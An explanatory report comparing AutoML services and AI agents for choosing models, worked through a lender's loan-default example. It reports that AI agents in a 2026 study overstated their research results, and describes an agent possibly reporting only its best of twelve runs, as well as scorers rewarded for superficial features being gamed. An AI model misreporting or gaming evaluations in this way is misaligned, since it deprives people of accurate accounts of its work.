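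In November 2022, AWS made ensembles easier to inspect by starting to list the base models that ran within each trial (*Amazon SageMaker Autopilot experiments run with Ensemble training mode provide additional metrics*, 2022). The lender can now see, for example, that a trial included boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. The list is useful, but it is much less than code that an analyst can edit and rerun, even though AWS promises customers "full control and visibility" in the announcement.

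The same update made Autopilot rank candidates in ensembling mode by prediction speed as well as the chosen measure. In AWS's example, two candidates have similar F1 scores of about 0.678, but one takes 0.43 seconds to return a prediction and the other 0.39, so Autopilot ranks the faster one first. For a lender with 300 applicants a day, this saves 12 seconds a day. The lender might well prefer the slower model if it were easier to explain, but Autopilot does not factor in how easy a model is to explain.

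The move to Canvas in November 2023 also affects who can see the code. AWS says its instructions for using Autopilot's screens, including how to open the notebooks, apply only to Studio Classic. Canvas offers charts and what-if analysis, in which a user changes an applicant's details and sees how the prediction changes. Programmers can still request a job's files through code, but a lender with no programmers may have to share the model with an outside data scientist to get the notebook.

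"White box" is therefore still a reasonable description of HPO mode for someone who can read Python, but it is a doubtful description of the lender's default job.

### What Autopilot produces after training

The leaderboard ranks the candidates and gives their scores on several measures. The lender can re-sort it and deploy a candidate other than the winner. According to AWS's *View model details*, users can also open a candidate to see its hyperparameters, but Autopilot generates feature importance and detailed performance information only for the top model.

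This makes it harder to choose a candidate other than the winner. Suppose the winner is a large ensemble with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853, and a single boosted-tree model comes second with 0.851. The lender might give up 0.002 for a simpler model, but it would have no detailed report on that model unless an analyst produced one separately.

The third report, on model insights, covers the winner's performance. For a yes-or-no prediction it includes a confusion matrix, which counts each kind of right and wrong answer, along with several charts. AWS's *View an Autopilot model performance report* gives an example with 3,333 cases. If the positive cases were defaulters, it would look like this:

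| | Model predicted repayment | Model predicted default |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 2,817 | 33 |
| Borrower defaulted | 130 | 353 |

The model is right 95% of the time, but the 130 defaulters it missed would cost the lender $650,000, while refusing the 33 good borrowers would cost only $16,500 in lost earnings. The lender has to calculate these costs itself because Autopilot counts mistakes without factoring in their cost.

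The matrix also reflects just one cut-off between predicted repayment and predicted default. An analyst could use the report's curves, which cover the full range of cut-offs, to look for one that loses less money. The report doesn't break the results down by age group or loan year. Its figures come from validation data, which Autopilot has already used to choose the winning model.

Autopilot saves its output, including the trained model, in the customer's own Amazon storage. The model file determines every prediction, but nobody could understand its hundreds of trees by reading them. The lender can learn more by experimenting with the model, for example by scoring two invented applicants who are identical except for their postcodes. If the lender dislikes the results, it can choose another candidate model, or change the settings or notebook and train again.

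### How the explanation report works

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot adds Model Explainability* (2021) announced another report, which covers feature attributions, or estimates of how much each input column contributed to a prediction. According to AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot*, the report uses tools from Clarify and a method called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations).

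SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who worked together. The columns are the players, and the reward is the difference between an applicant's prediction and a baseline, such as the prediction for an average applicant. The software adds the applicant's real values one column at a time and records how the prediction changes. Each change depends on which columns came earlier, so a column's contribution is its average change over every possible order.

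Suppose the model uses only income and loan amount, and the baseline predicted risk of default is 10%. Using only one applicant's real income raises the predicted risk to 16%, using only their real loan amount raises it to 12%, and using both raises it to 24%.

| Order | Points added by income | Points added by loan amount |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| Loan amount first | 24 − 12 = 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
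| Average | 9 | 5 |

The contributions add up to 14 points, the gap between 10% and 24%. With 39 columns there are 2³⁹ combinations, about 550 billion, so the software estimates the contributions from a sample. Autopilot combines the contributions from many predictions into a chart of each column's overall importance.

SHAP results depend on the choice of baseline. An applicant's income might add 9 points compared with the average applicant but 14 compared with a typical approved borrower. SHAP also describes only how the model behaves. If income has a high contribution, the model relies on it, but a raise would not necessarily make the borrower more likely to repay.

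AWS sensibly suggests using the report to check that important columns make business sense. The late-fee column would stand out again. AWS also suggests checking fairness by confirming that sensitive columns have low importance, but this is a weak test. If the lender deletes the ethnicity column, its importance is zero, yet the model may still treat ethnic groups differently because postcodes carry some of the same information.

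### The tools AWS closed to new customers

AWS closed Clarify and two other tools for checking models, Debugger and Model Monitor, to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to Classmethod. Debugger records what happens inside a training run, and Model Monitor checks whether a model in use still works well. Existing customers can keep using all three, but AWS plans no new features.

AWS argues in *Clarify availability change* that customers can do this work without Clarify. It describes Clarify's bias metrics as published formulas that customers can calculate with free Python packages. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of applicants over 40 and 68% of younger ones. One Clarify metric is the difference between those rates, 12 percentage points, and another is their ratio, 68/80 = 0.85. AWS also points out that Clarify itself uses the open-source SHAP library, which anyone can install.

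The calculations are available elsewhere, as AWS says, but the customer's own staff now have to write or adapt the code, test it and keep it running. AWS provides free examples, including a notebook that runs SHAP on a deployed model. This is reasonable for a bank with a data science team, but a lender that chose AutoML because it had no programmers now has to do the kind of work it was paying to avoid.

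The replacements for Model Monitor show how much judgement this can involve. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools that compare recent applicants with the training data and send an alert when too many columns have drifted. By default, one tool sends an alert when more than 30% of the columns have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. With the lender's 39 inputs, the first would send an alert after 12 columns had drifted and the second after two.

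The default alerts for prediction quality are poorly suited to this lender. One goes off if accuracy falls below 80%, so it would not go off even for a model that predicts everyone will repay. Another goes off if the F1 score falls below 0.70. Ensembling scored below that in AWS's tests on files of 1 to 5 MB, so this alert could go off as soon as the model is in use. The lender can change these thresholds if it knows they need changing.

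Debugger's main users write their own training code, so it matters less to this lender. AWS's *Debugger availability change* directs those users to MLflow for recording experiments, TensorBoard for looking inside models, and CloudWatch for monitoring machines.

AWS has not explained what the Clarify closure means for Autopilot's explanation report. Its closure notice does not mention Autopilot, and its page on Autopilot explanations still describes the Clarify tools without distinguishing between old and new customers. There are some signs that the report survives. The closures did not affect Canvas, and AWS's *CandidateArtifactLocations* still lists the location of a candidate's explanation files as a required field. Autopilot may well keep running Clarify in the background for everyone. A new customer who needs the report can check for it with a small test job before relying on it.

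### How the other services compare

Google's, Microsoft's and Databricks' products differ in what they let users see and change. Microsoft's *Set up no-code Automated ML training for tabular data* describes how to use Azure's version without programming. Databricks users can exclude some kinds of model and choose a date column for splitting the data, according to the company's *Regression with AutoML*. With a date column, the lender would not have to prepare separate files for older and newer loans.

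The table lists the Azure features available in 2025 and the Databricks features from versions before the company removed AutoML from its standard environment.

| | Autopilot | Google AutoML | Azure Automated ML | Databricks AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of algorithms | User can select from a list | Google chooses in the simpler product; the fuller one has more controls | User can allow or block algorithms | User can exclude some packages |
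| Data split | Percentage or separate validation file | Training, validation and test sets, or the user's own split | Automatic or the user's own validation data | Can follow a date column |
| Limits on the search | Number of candidates and time | Training budget | Number of trials and time | Time |
| View of the search | Editable notebook in HPO mode; unclear in ensembling mode | Diagram of each stage in the fuller product | Training code for a finished model | Editable notebook for each trial |
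| Feature attributions | SHAP through Clarify; unclear for new customers | Vertex Explainable AI, until March 2027 | Available for the best model | SHAP code in the notebooks |
| Status in late 2026 | On sale; main interface now in Canvas | On sale for tables; text and video products closed | On sale | Removed from version 18.0; users can install it separately |

Databricks lets an analyst see and change the most, because every trial comes with code they can read, edit and rerun. Notebooks a customer has already saved will also outlast the service. Google's fuller product is probably the closest alternative for someone who wants to see the search without reading code. New customers of Amazon or Google should plan to run SHAP themselves.

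## How an AI agent chooses a model from a written request

Autopilot and its rivals start from a table in which one column holds the right answers. AWS now also offers services that start from a written request. The user describes a goal, and an agent does most of the remaining work. An agent is an AI system built on a language model that plans and carries out a task in several steps.

AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker Data Agent for analytics and AI/ML development* (2025) describes an agent that turns a written prompt into a plan and code inside a notebook. The lender could give such an agent its original problem by typing "predict which of these borrowers will default", and could still check the resulting model against the default column.

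Other requests come without a column of right answers. Suppose the lender's loan officers write a paragraph of notes on each applicant, and the lender wants a language model to read the notes and flag anyone who may soon lose income. The flag could become a fortieth input to the model that predicts loan defaults. But nobody has recorded which past notes deserved a flag, so someone has to supply those answers before anyone can compare models.

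### AWS's agent for customising language models

In May 2026 AWS released an agent for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a customer's examples. Developers describe what they want to a coding agent, such as Amazon's Kiro or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026). AWS supplies the agent with "skills", which are instructions for particular jobs. The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine-tuning to SageMaker* counts nine, covering the work from checking the dataset to deployment.

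The agent recommends a training method, converts the data to the right format, runs the training and hands over the code as notebooks. It has three main methods to choose from:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, such as 2,000 notes that loan officers have already flagged or cleared.
- Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. AWS recommends this for adjusting tone.
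- Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt answers and rewards the good ones. It suits tasks where software can check whether an answer is right.

AWS says the agent cuts a months-long process to days or hours. The lender would probably need supervised fine-tuning, and the slowest part might be getting loan officers to label 2,000 notes.

The user approves decisions along the way, at least during evaluation. skills.sh's *Model Evaluation* reproduces AWS's instructions for that stage. The agent must raise one decision at a time and wait for the user to agree before moving on. It must not ask for anything already in the conversation or a saved plan. Autopilot, by contrast, takes its settings at the start and then runs. Frequent approval gives the lender more chances to object, but a lender who cannot tell two measures apart will probably accept whichever the agent suggests.

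### How SageMaker AI optimizer searches

SageMaker AI optimizer, which dates from November 29, 2026, uses an AI agent to search for a language model. The agent first drafts evaluation data and the criteria for a good answer. For the lender, these might be 100 sample notes, the correct flag for each, and a requirement to get 90% right. The agent then writes scorers, the programs or grading instructions used to mark each model's answers. Finally, it tests and ranks both proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose trained weights anyone can download.

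If no model passes, the agent tries fixes, starting with the cheapest:

| Fix | What changes | What it could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The written instructions | Adding "treat seasonal work as income at risk" |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Training on 2,000 notes labelled by loan officers |
| Hyperparameter tuning | The settings for fine-tuning | Repeating the training at eight learning speeds |
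| Reinforcement learning | The weights, using scores for the model's own attempts | Rewarding correct flags over many attempts at each note |

This order makes sense because testing a new prompt means running 100 notes again, while trying eight learning speeds means eight training runs. The order also gives the pass mark more influence than any single setting has in Autopilot, which completes its trials and picks the best candidate. The lender might get an ordinary model with a better prompt if the pass mark is 85%, but might pay for every fix in the table if it is 95%.

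The lender therefore gains most by stepping in before the first ranking, when it can still change the sample notes, the scorers and the pass mark. Approving a later training run is mostly a decision about money. The rule about waiting for agreement comes from AWS's evaluation skill, so a lender using the optimizer should check where the optimizer pauses.

### When the agent also writes the test

Autopilot's user supplies the target column and can set the measure used to compare models. The lender's default column records what borrowers did, whichever algorithm is chosen. But an agent that writes the sample notes, the correct answers and the scorers can make the same mistake in all three. If it assumes that seasonal work is secure, it may label seasonal workers as safe and then give the highest score to a model that also labels them safe.

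The agent can also choose the wrong model when every label in its test is right, because the test notes may not resemble the lender's real ones. Suppose 90 of the agent's 100 notes mention the risk plainly ("contract ends in June") and 10 only hint at it ("hopes the new manager keeps the team"), while 40% of the lender's real notes only hint at it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on plain notes | 98% | 92% |
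| Correct on hints | 50% | 80% |
| Score on the agent's test | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Score on the lender's real mix | 78.8% | 87.2% |

The agent would choose model A and report a score of 93%, although model B is more than eight points better at the lender's job. Because 93% is above the pass mark of 90%, the agent would also not try any fixes.

The lender can guard against wrong labels with fairly little work by having a loan officer check a random sample. If 10% of the agent's labels were wrong, a check of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of finding no errors. This check would not reveal a shortage of hints, because every label could be correct even if hints were scarce. To detect a shortage, the lender needs to build the test from a random sample of its own notes. AWS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an index of its technical posts, lists new features for generating artificial examples, labelling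 data automatically and bringing in experts to review the data.

AWS's agent uses a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, which is convenient when there is no single correct wording. In its guidance on automatic prompt improvement, AWS warns that a judge that sets its own weights for each quality may change them from one answer to the next. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity, and model B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70% and clarity for 30%, A wins 0.81 to 0.76. If accuracy counts for only 40%, B wins 0.82 to 0.72. AWS recommends fixing the weights in advance.

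AWS also warns about scorers that reward superficial features. If a scorer gives points for the word "sure", the software will find prompts that put "sure" in every answer. A scorer that rewarded the lender's model for mentioning income could fail in the same way. It is much safer to check whether the model raised the correct flag.

Users can choose how models are evaluated. AWS's *SageMaker Custom Scorer Evaluation* shows that SageMaker accepts a customer's own scoring function. In the prompt-improvement tool, users can write criteria, define a judge or supply code, but if they do none of these, the tool applies a default evaluation, according to AWS's *Define evaluation methods*. A lender in a hurry could easily end up using a test it has never read. For the loan notes, the scorer could be a few lines of code that compare each flag with a loan officer's answer, so there is little reason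 to use a judge.

### Choosing a model for every request

The lender may not need to settle on one model. On December 1, 2026, AWS introduced smart routing for Bedrock, its platform for running language models. Smart routing picks a model for each request (EconoTimes, *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls*, 2026). It is in gated preview, so customers need AWS's permission to use it. The router's choice depends on the complexity of the prompt, each model's performance, and the customer's quality target and budget (何, *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本*, 2026). A hard programming problem might go to the most powerful model and a routine summary to a small one. In benchmark tests, routing cost 40% to 50% less than always using the most powerful model in the same family.

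AWS has published more about how its older product, intelligent prompt routing, chooses a model. The user picks a fallback model and a threshold, and the software predicts how good each model's response to each prompt would be. AWS explains that with a threshold of 10%, the software uses another model only if its response is predicted to be at least 10% better than the fallback's. If the fallback's predicted quality is 0.80, a model at 0.85 does not get the request, but one at 0.92 does.

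These are predictions made before any model has answered, and their quality depends on the data AWS used to train the router. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing についてまとめてみた* quotes AWS's warning that routing may not be ideal for unusual or specialised tasks. Loan officers' notes may well be specialised. A short note can also look simple but contain a hint that only a strong model would catch.

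Routing can save money but lower quality. A rival router from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

That trade makes sense only when failures are cheap. Suppose the strong model charges 2 cents to read a note. Routing would save about 1.3 cents per note but add one failure for every ten notes, so it saves money only if a failure costs less than about 13 cents. With 300 applicants a day, routing would save about $120 a month before counting the cost of failures. The lender loses $5,000 on a default, so the savings would disappear even if very few missed flags led to one. Smart routing may perform better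 than Cloudflare's product, but the lender would still have little to gain.

AWS gives customers ways to limit the risk. In shadow mode, a company can compare the router's decisions with its real traffic before letting the router take over. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reported from the launch that administrators can also decide which models each group of users may call and cap their spending. The lender could use shadow mode for a month and have loan officers check the notes that the router would have sent to a weaker model.

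Routing also makes the lender's decisions harder to trace. Two people who apply on the same morning could have their notes read by different models. If one of them complains, the lender needs to know which model read that person's note, so it should save the model's name and version with every flag.

### How reliable agents are at this work

The 2026 evidence on agents comes mainly from research and engineering tasks, many of them harder than choosing a model for a lender. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that their models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human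 technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human technique had raised a score from 50 to 70, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 53 and Claude Fable 5 to 50.4.

The agents also overstated these results in their write-ups. The article's subtitle answers its own question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

The low scores are weak evidence about the lender's task, which is to choose among existing methods rather than invent new ones. Owen and Bye list improving a defined metric, creating datasets and relevant software engineering among the things AI can already do. An agent with a sound test to optimize for may therefore do the lender's job well. The overstated write-ups are more worrying, because the lender would rely on the same kind of report to decide whether to use the model.

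AI agents can do one part of a machine-learning project well and another badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. A lender's project includes some of each kind of work, so an agent that monitors the training well might still deploy the model badly. Figures like these date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

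None of these results shows whether an agent would beat Autopilot on a table of loans. An agent might do better because it could read a description of the late-fee column and spot the leakage, or ask why so many self-employed borrowers left their income blank. Autopilot's search is narrower, but it follows set rules and scores every candidate the same way.

The lender could run the comparison itself. It would set aside 3,000 loans, give the agent and Autopilot the other 17,000 with the same time and budget, and score each final model once on the 3,000. The agent must not have access to those 3,000 loans, even through shared storage.

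### Explanations, code and logs

Supporters of agents can reply that an agent is easier to question than Autopilot, because the lender can ask the agent why it rejected a model and get an answer in plain English. AWS says that its customisation agent leaves reusable, editable code for transparency and reproducibility, and the evaluation skill refers to a saved plan and a file recording the state of the work. This could be an improvement for a lender whose Autopilot job ran in ensembling mode.

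The code deserves more trust than the explanation, because the lender's analyst can rerun it and see whether the score is the same. The explanation is new text that the agent generates when someone asks, and it may be wrong about what happened. Suppose the agent reports that fine-tuning raised the score from 84% to 89%. It might have trained 12 versions, tested them all on the same 100 notes and reported the best. The gain of five notes could then be mostly luck, and the lender would learn about the other 11 versions only from the logs.

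Asking a second AI system to review the report may not be enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, concludes that its automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A review that also covered the files the work produced exposed three kinds of failure.

With a notebook of complete code, the lender can repeat the training that the agent chose, but the notebook may not include the options the agent considered and dropped. Running the agent again may not recover them, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. The lender should therefore have the agent save, as it works, the original request, every version of the test, every test result and the reason for each decision. Someone who can read code then has to compare the final report with those files, and a lender with no programmers would have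 to hire someone to do this.

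## Four views on leaving model selection to a service

The lender can leave the choice of model to a search like Autopilot's or to an agent, but people who build and study these tools disagree about whether it should. Some would let the software choose and judge the result by testing it. Others would automate the choice but show the user how the software made it, keep people involved throughout, or restrict the search to models that people can read. Few of them want the lender to pick tree depths by hand.

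### Let the service choose and test the result

The case for using a service starts with a shortage of experts. Das and colleagues observe that companies struggle to find enough data scientists, and that even experts need a lot of trial and error because the right choices differ between applications. They think a business that wants to find out what machine learning is worth to it takes a bigger risk by hiring a professional, because that costs more than using a service. Wang, Weisz and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, quote a manager at IBM who asked who wants to keep paying data scientists $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps. For the lender, that salary equals the losses on 40 defaults.

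Tuning by hand also tends to leave a poor record. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) examined research papers on predicting software faults. Of the 41 that discussed tuning, 31 named the method, 14 gave the ranges searched and only 4 reported the best settings. Researchers have good reason to document their steps for other researchers, so a busy analyst at a lender may well write down less.

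An automated tool can keep its own record of the work. In *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a product manager in retail pointed out that data scientists often change jobs and that the tool's history would still be there for whoever came next. A biomedical researcher said the software had found models the researcher would never have tried, and that these beat the conventional choices.

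*Making a Science of Model Search* (2012) gives a more basic reason to prefer a systematic search. In earlier experiments, the performance of a single family of image-recognition models had ranged from chance to the best then known, depending only on the hyperparameters. The useful question is therefore how good a configuration a particular search procedure can find in a given time, not how good a type of model is on a dataset. That question can be answered only if the procedure is defined. The paper acknowledges that an algorithm's inventor can tune it efficiently by hand, but this tuning is hard for anyone else to reproduce.

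*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that people who study each result before choosing the next trial can end up exploiting chance patterns in the validation data. This is also a risk with automatic search, which reuses the same data, often many more times, so the point about records is stronger.

*Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) shows how far this view can go. Its developers had built a system that worked well on large datasets but offered so many ways to run the search that users might set it up badly. They then automated those choices too, aiming for "truly hands-free AutoML".

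Most practitioners surveyed for *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) tuned hyperparameters by hand, although the researchers knew of no hard evidence that this beats methods such as Bayesian optimisation.

On this view, the lender should score the winning model once on an untouched test set. If the model would make money on those loans, the lender can use it without knowing how many trees it contains.

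This view would be less convincing if experts regularly beat the service on fresh data for the same money, or if models passed the test and then failed in use, as one that relied on late fees would. To catch such a model, the lender has to test it on records as they stood on the day of application.

The claim that a search can be repeated also needs checking. According to *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, replicating a Bayesian search requires fixed random seeds, the search space, the rule for picking the next setting, and the second model that predicts errors, along with that model's settings. A customer of a hosted service may not have all of these, and the provider can change the software between runs. To test repeatability, the lender could run the same job twice, a month apart, and compare the winning models.

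### Automate the work but show it

Das and colleagues built Autopilot, a one-click product, but they do not think one click is enough. They write that the one-click approach fails in a "non-negligible fraction of cases", for example because the software misread a column, the data was too skewed, or the problem needed a business rule that the software could not infer. In their tests on 176 tables, 93.2% of jobs finished, and Autopilot matched or beat a single untuned XGBoost model only 78.7% of the time.

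Without access to the pipelines, a user whose job goes wrong has to accept a poor model or start again by hand. Das and colleagues wanted to offer a middle option, so the editable notebook lets a data scientist correct the faulty part and have the software redo the rest.

They also argue that beginners can learn from the code by following a pipeline step by step, adding columns or records, and seeing how the model changes. Some of the data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed liked this idea, and one said generated code would provide an example to practise from when building an unfamiliar kind of model.

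A data scientist at a small healthcare company told Xin and colleagues about a cloud tool that had reported 94% accuracy for a model. When the team ran the model itself, the accuracy was much lower. It took a couple of hours to work out how the model was built. The data scientist had hoped to learn from the tool, but gave up on it and went back to building models by hand.

For the lender, this view means running the one-click job, saving the notebook, and calling in an analyst if the result is disappointing. The last step is weak because Das and colleagues expect people to open the notebook when performance is unsatisfactory, but the late-fee column would make performance look excellent. Automatic checks may not help much. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that one tool detected leakage only when a column had a correlation of about 99.99% with the target. A very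 good score is therefore at least as strong a reason to read the code as a bad one.

The case for giving users the code behind their model would weaken if users who had it built no better models, and caught no more mistakes, than users who did not. The case also depends on the provider continuing to supply the code. Das and colleagues call transparency a key advantage of Autopilot and a reason customers adopt it, but a lender with a small dataset may no longer get the notebook that contains the code.

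### Keep people in the selection throughout

Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM and showed them a demonstration of an automated tool. Nearly all thought such tools were the future of their field, including one who said "I hate it". But most expected to work alongside the software, because some of the knowledge needed was not in the data. In medical claims, for example, an emergency room visit can appear as a set of procedure codes, and someone who knows the system has to say which ones count. The lender has a similar problem if "default" could mean a missed payment, a renegotiated loan or a debt it has written off.

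Another interviewee worried about what people would no longer learn if a service did the work. An analyst who spends a week cleaning loan records learns how the branches fill in forms, and may remember this when a model behaves oddly a year later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool should show users which models it considered and rejected, and give them the final say over every part of the pipeline.

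After interviewing 16 people who had used AutoML at work, Xin and colleagues argued that complete automation is neither realistic nor desirable. They would like to drop the name "Auto-ML". Six of the 16, including a data scientist who worked on credit scoring, went back to building models by hand when a project was critical.

One of the six had rated a tool's transparency at five out of five. This researcher could log every run and inspect every model's structure, but still had "no idea what it's doing" and did not feel able to approve the model for use. This directly challenges Das and colleagues, because if this researcher is typical, reading the lender's notebook is a poor substitute for having made some of the choices in it.

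Users without enough control often improvise. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) found that 19 users faced limited customisation, a lack of transparency and privacy concerns. They worked around these problems by reshaping their data, checking results by hand or building their own charts, and some built their own AutoML tools. The lender does something similar if it gives each defaulter a weight of 10, because this turns a fact about its business into a number the software accepts.

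The best-known statement of this view, *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024), comes from people who helped create AutoML. It calls for tools designed around their users. Frank Hutter, a co-author, helped develop Auto-WEKA and worked on *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* with Marius Lindauer and Matthias Feurer. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues still want software to choose hyperparameters, a tedious task that they think people do badly.

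Lindauer and colleagues object to tools that take one request and return one model. Users often discover what they want only after seeing some results. A lender, for instance, may not realise that it objects to a model that relies heavily on postcodes until it gets one. Lindauer and colleagues use the example of a bank's credit-risk model, which the bank may be legally required to explain. A search that ignores this requirement could choose a very complex model that is only marginally better than a simple one.

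One remedy they suggest is preference learning, in which the user compares candidate models and the software infers what the user values, so the user doesn't have to write those preferences as a formula. The lender might see one model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853 that uses all 39 columns, and another with 0.849 that uses eight. If the lender picks the second, the software infers that the lender will accept a drop of 0.004 in exchange for using 31 fewer columns, and it can look for more models of that kind.

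Lindauer and colleagues accept that this takes up experts' valuable time, but argue that combining people and software need not raise the total cost, because each is good at what the other does badly. They also accept that a person can steer the search towards an unfair model as well as away from one, but think removing human oversight would be far more dangerous. These judgements are reasonable, but the paper does not measure either effect.

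Lindauer and colleagues see language models as a promising way for people without technical training to take part. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) notes that users of existing systems that turn plain language into commands must already know AutoML terms to benefit. The design it proposes, for text and images, uses language models to identify the type of data, prepare it, choose a model, write the code and tune the settings. This makes the software easier to use by giving it more of the decisions, which differs somewhat from the participation Lindauer and colleagues had in mind.

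The interviews are also limited as evidence. They record the opinions of people whose jobs automation might change, and Wang and colleagues note that full automation was perhaps more attractive to managers. The interviews predate agents that can read a column's description and ask about it, so some of the examples of what software cannot know are out of date. But an agent still cannot read facts that nobody has written down, such as when only a branch manager knows that the branch stopped recording late payments in 2023.

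Lindauer and colleagues make the testable prediction that a human-centred version of AutoML could achieve better performance and higher ethical and safety standards than the current form can. If experiments showed that people who steer the search get no better models and catch no more errors than the search alone, the time they spend steering would be hard to justify.

### Search only among models that people can read

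Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should be made with models people can understand directly. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. The paper is about models in general, but it implies that an AutoML service choosing a model for loan decisions should search only among models people can understand.

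Rudin argues that an explanation, which would persuade many people to accept a black box, cannot be completely faithful to the model. It is a second, simpler account of the model, and if it were completely faithful, nobody would need the original. If an explanation matched the lender's model for 90% of its 300 daily applicants, it would be wrong for the other 30, and the lender would not know which ones they were.

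Complicated models also create more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American bail and parole decisions, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 32% of the lender's applications would have an error in at least one of the 39 inputs. With a five-input model, only about 5% would have an error that could affect the score.

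A readable model is also easier to combine with facts that aren't in the data. If an applicant has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, a loan officer using a scorecard can see how many points income is worth and adjust the total. With an ensemble of several hundred trees, the officer can only guess how much difference the new job should make.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for tables with meaningful columns like the lender's. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to such models, and one of the IBM consultants interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that random forests generally perform "way better" than logistic regression. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, which won a prize, and Rudin reports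 that its readability did not reduce its performance.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. When data is limited, no single model is clearly best, and many different models will be almost equally accurate. If this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. With 300 defaulters among 3,000 test loans, the standard error of an area under the ROC curve near 0.85 is about 0.014, so the lender may well have many models that it can hardly tell apart. By this argument, a good readable model is likely, but not guaranteed for every dataset.

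Finding that model requires a different search. Rudin adds a penalty for size to the quantity that the software minimises:

best model = argmin [error + λ × size]

For a decision tree, size can be the number of leaves, the final groups into which the tree sorts cases. λ is the amount of error the user would accept to have one leaf fewer. Rudin measures error as the share of cases the model gets wrong, but the lender could instead use 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. Suppose a tree with 200 leaves has an error of 0.150, one with 12 leaves has an error of 0.158, and λ is 0.0001. Adding λ to the error for each leaf gives 0.170 for the large tree and 0.159 for the small one, so the small tree is chosen because its total is lower. If λ were 0.00001, the totals would be 0.152 and 0.158, and the large tree would be chosen. The lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable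 model, and setting λ makes that decision explicit.

Autopilot is not designed for this kind of search. The lender could restrict it to linear models, but once the software has split incomes into bands and given every job type its own column, a linear model might have hundreds of terms. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle roughly seven items at once. None of Autopilot's algorithms is designed to produce a short list of rules or a scorecard, so the lender would probably need other software, such as the open-source CORELS, which Rudin's paper describes.

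Rudin admits that readable models take more effort to build. They can be harder to compute, they require people who know the subject area, and many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. But for important decisions, Rudin argues, the extra work costs less than a flawed model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that habit is part of the problem, since machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing adverts, and most people who use it never try to build a readable model.

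Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well, and Rudin suggests it could cover credit scoring. The milder would let companies use a black box but make them report how accurate readable models were on the same problem. Rudin concedes that the ban could discourage useful products if applied too broadly. The lender could adopt the milder rule voluntarily by building a scorecard alongside the Autopilot model and recording the difference in accuracy.

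That comparison could also show that Rudin is wrong about this lender. Suppose a carefully built scorecard refused as many people as the ensemble but missed 10 more defaulters per 3,000 applicants. It would also turn away 10 more good borrowers, so it would cost the lender about $55,000 more: $50,000 in defaults and $5,000 in lost earnings. A lender might reasonably decide that this is too much to pay for a model it can read.

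### How the advice differs for the lender

Suppose the lender is choosing between the ensemble from the earlier example, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.853, and a ten-line scorecard with 0.845.

| View | Before the search | Which model to use | What the lender needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the result | Set aside loans for a final test | The ensemble, if it passes | Someone who can design a fair test |
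| Show the work | Generate the pipelines and save the code | The ensemble, or an edited pipeline if it disappoints | Someone who can read Python |
| Keep people involved | Ask loan officers what the columns mean | Whichever model the staff prefer after several rounds | Loan officers' time |
| Readable models only | Rule out models too long to read | The scorecard | Someone who can build readable models |

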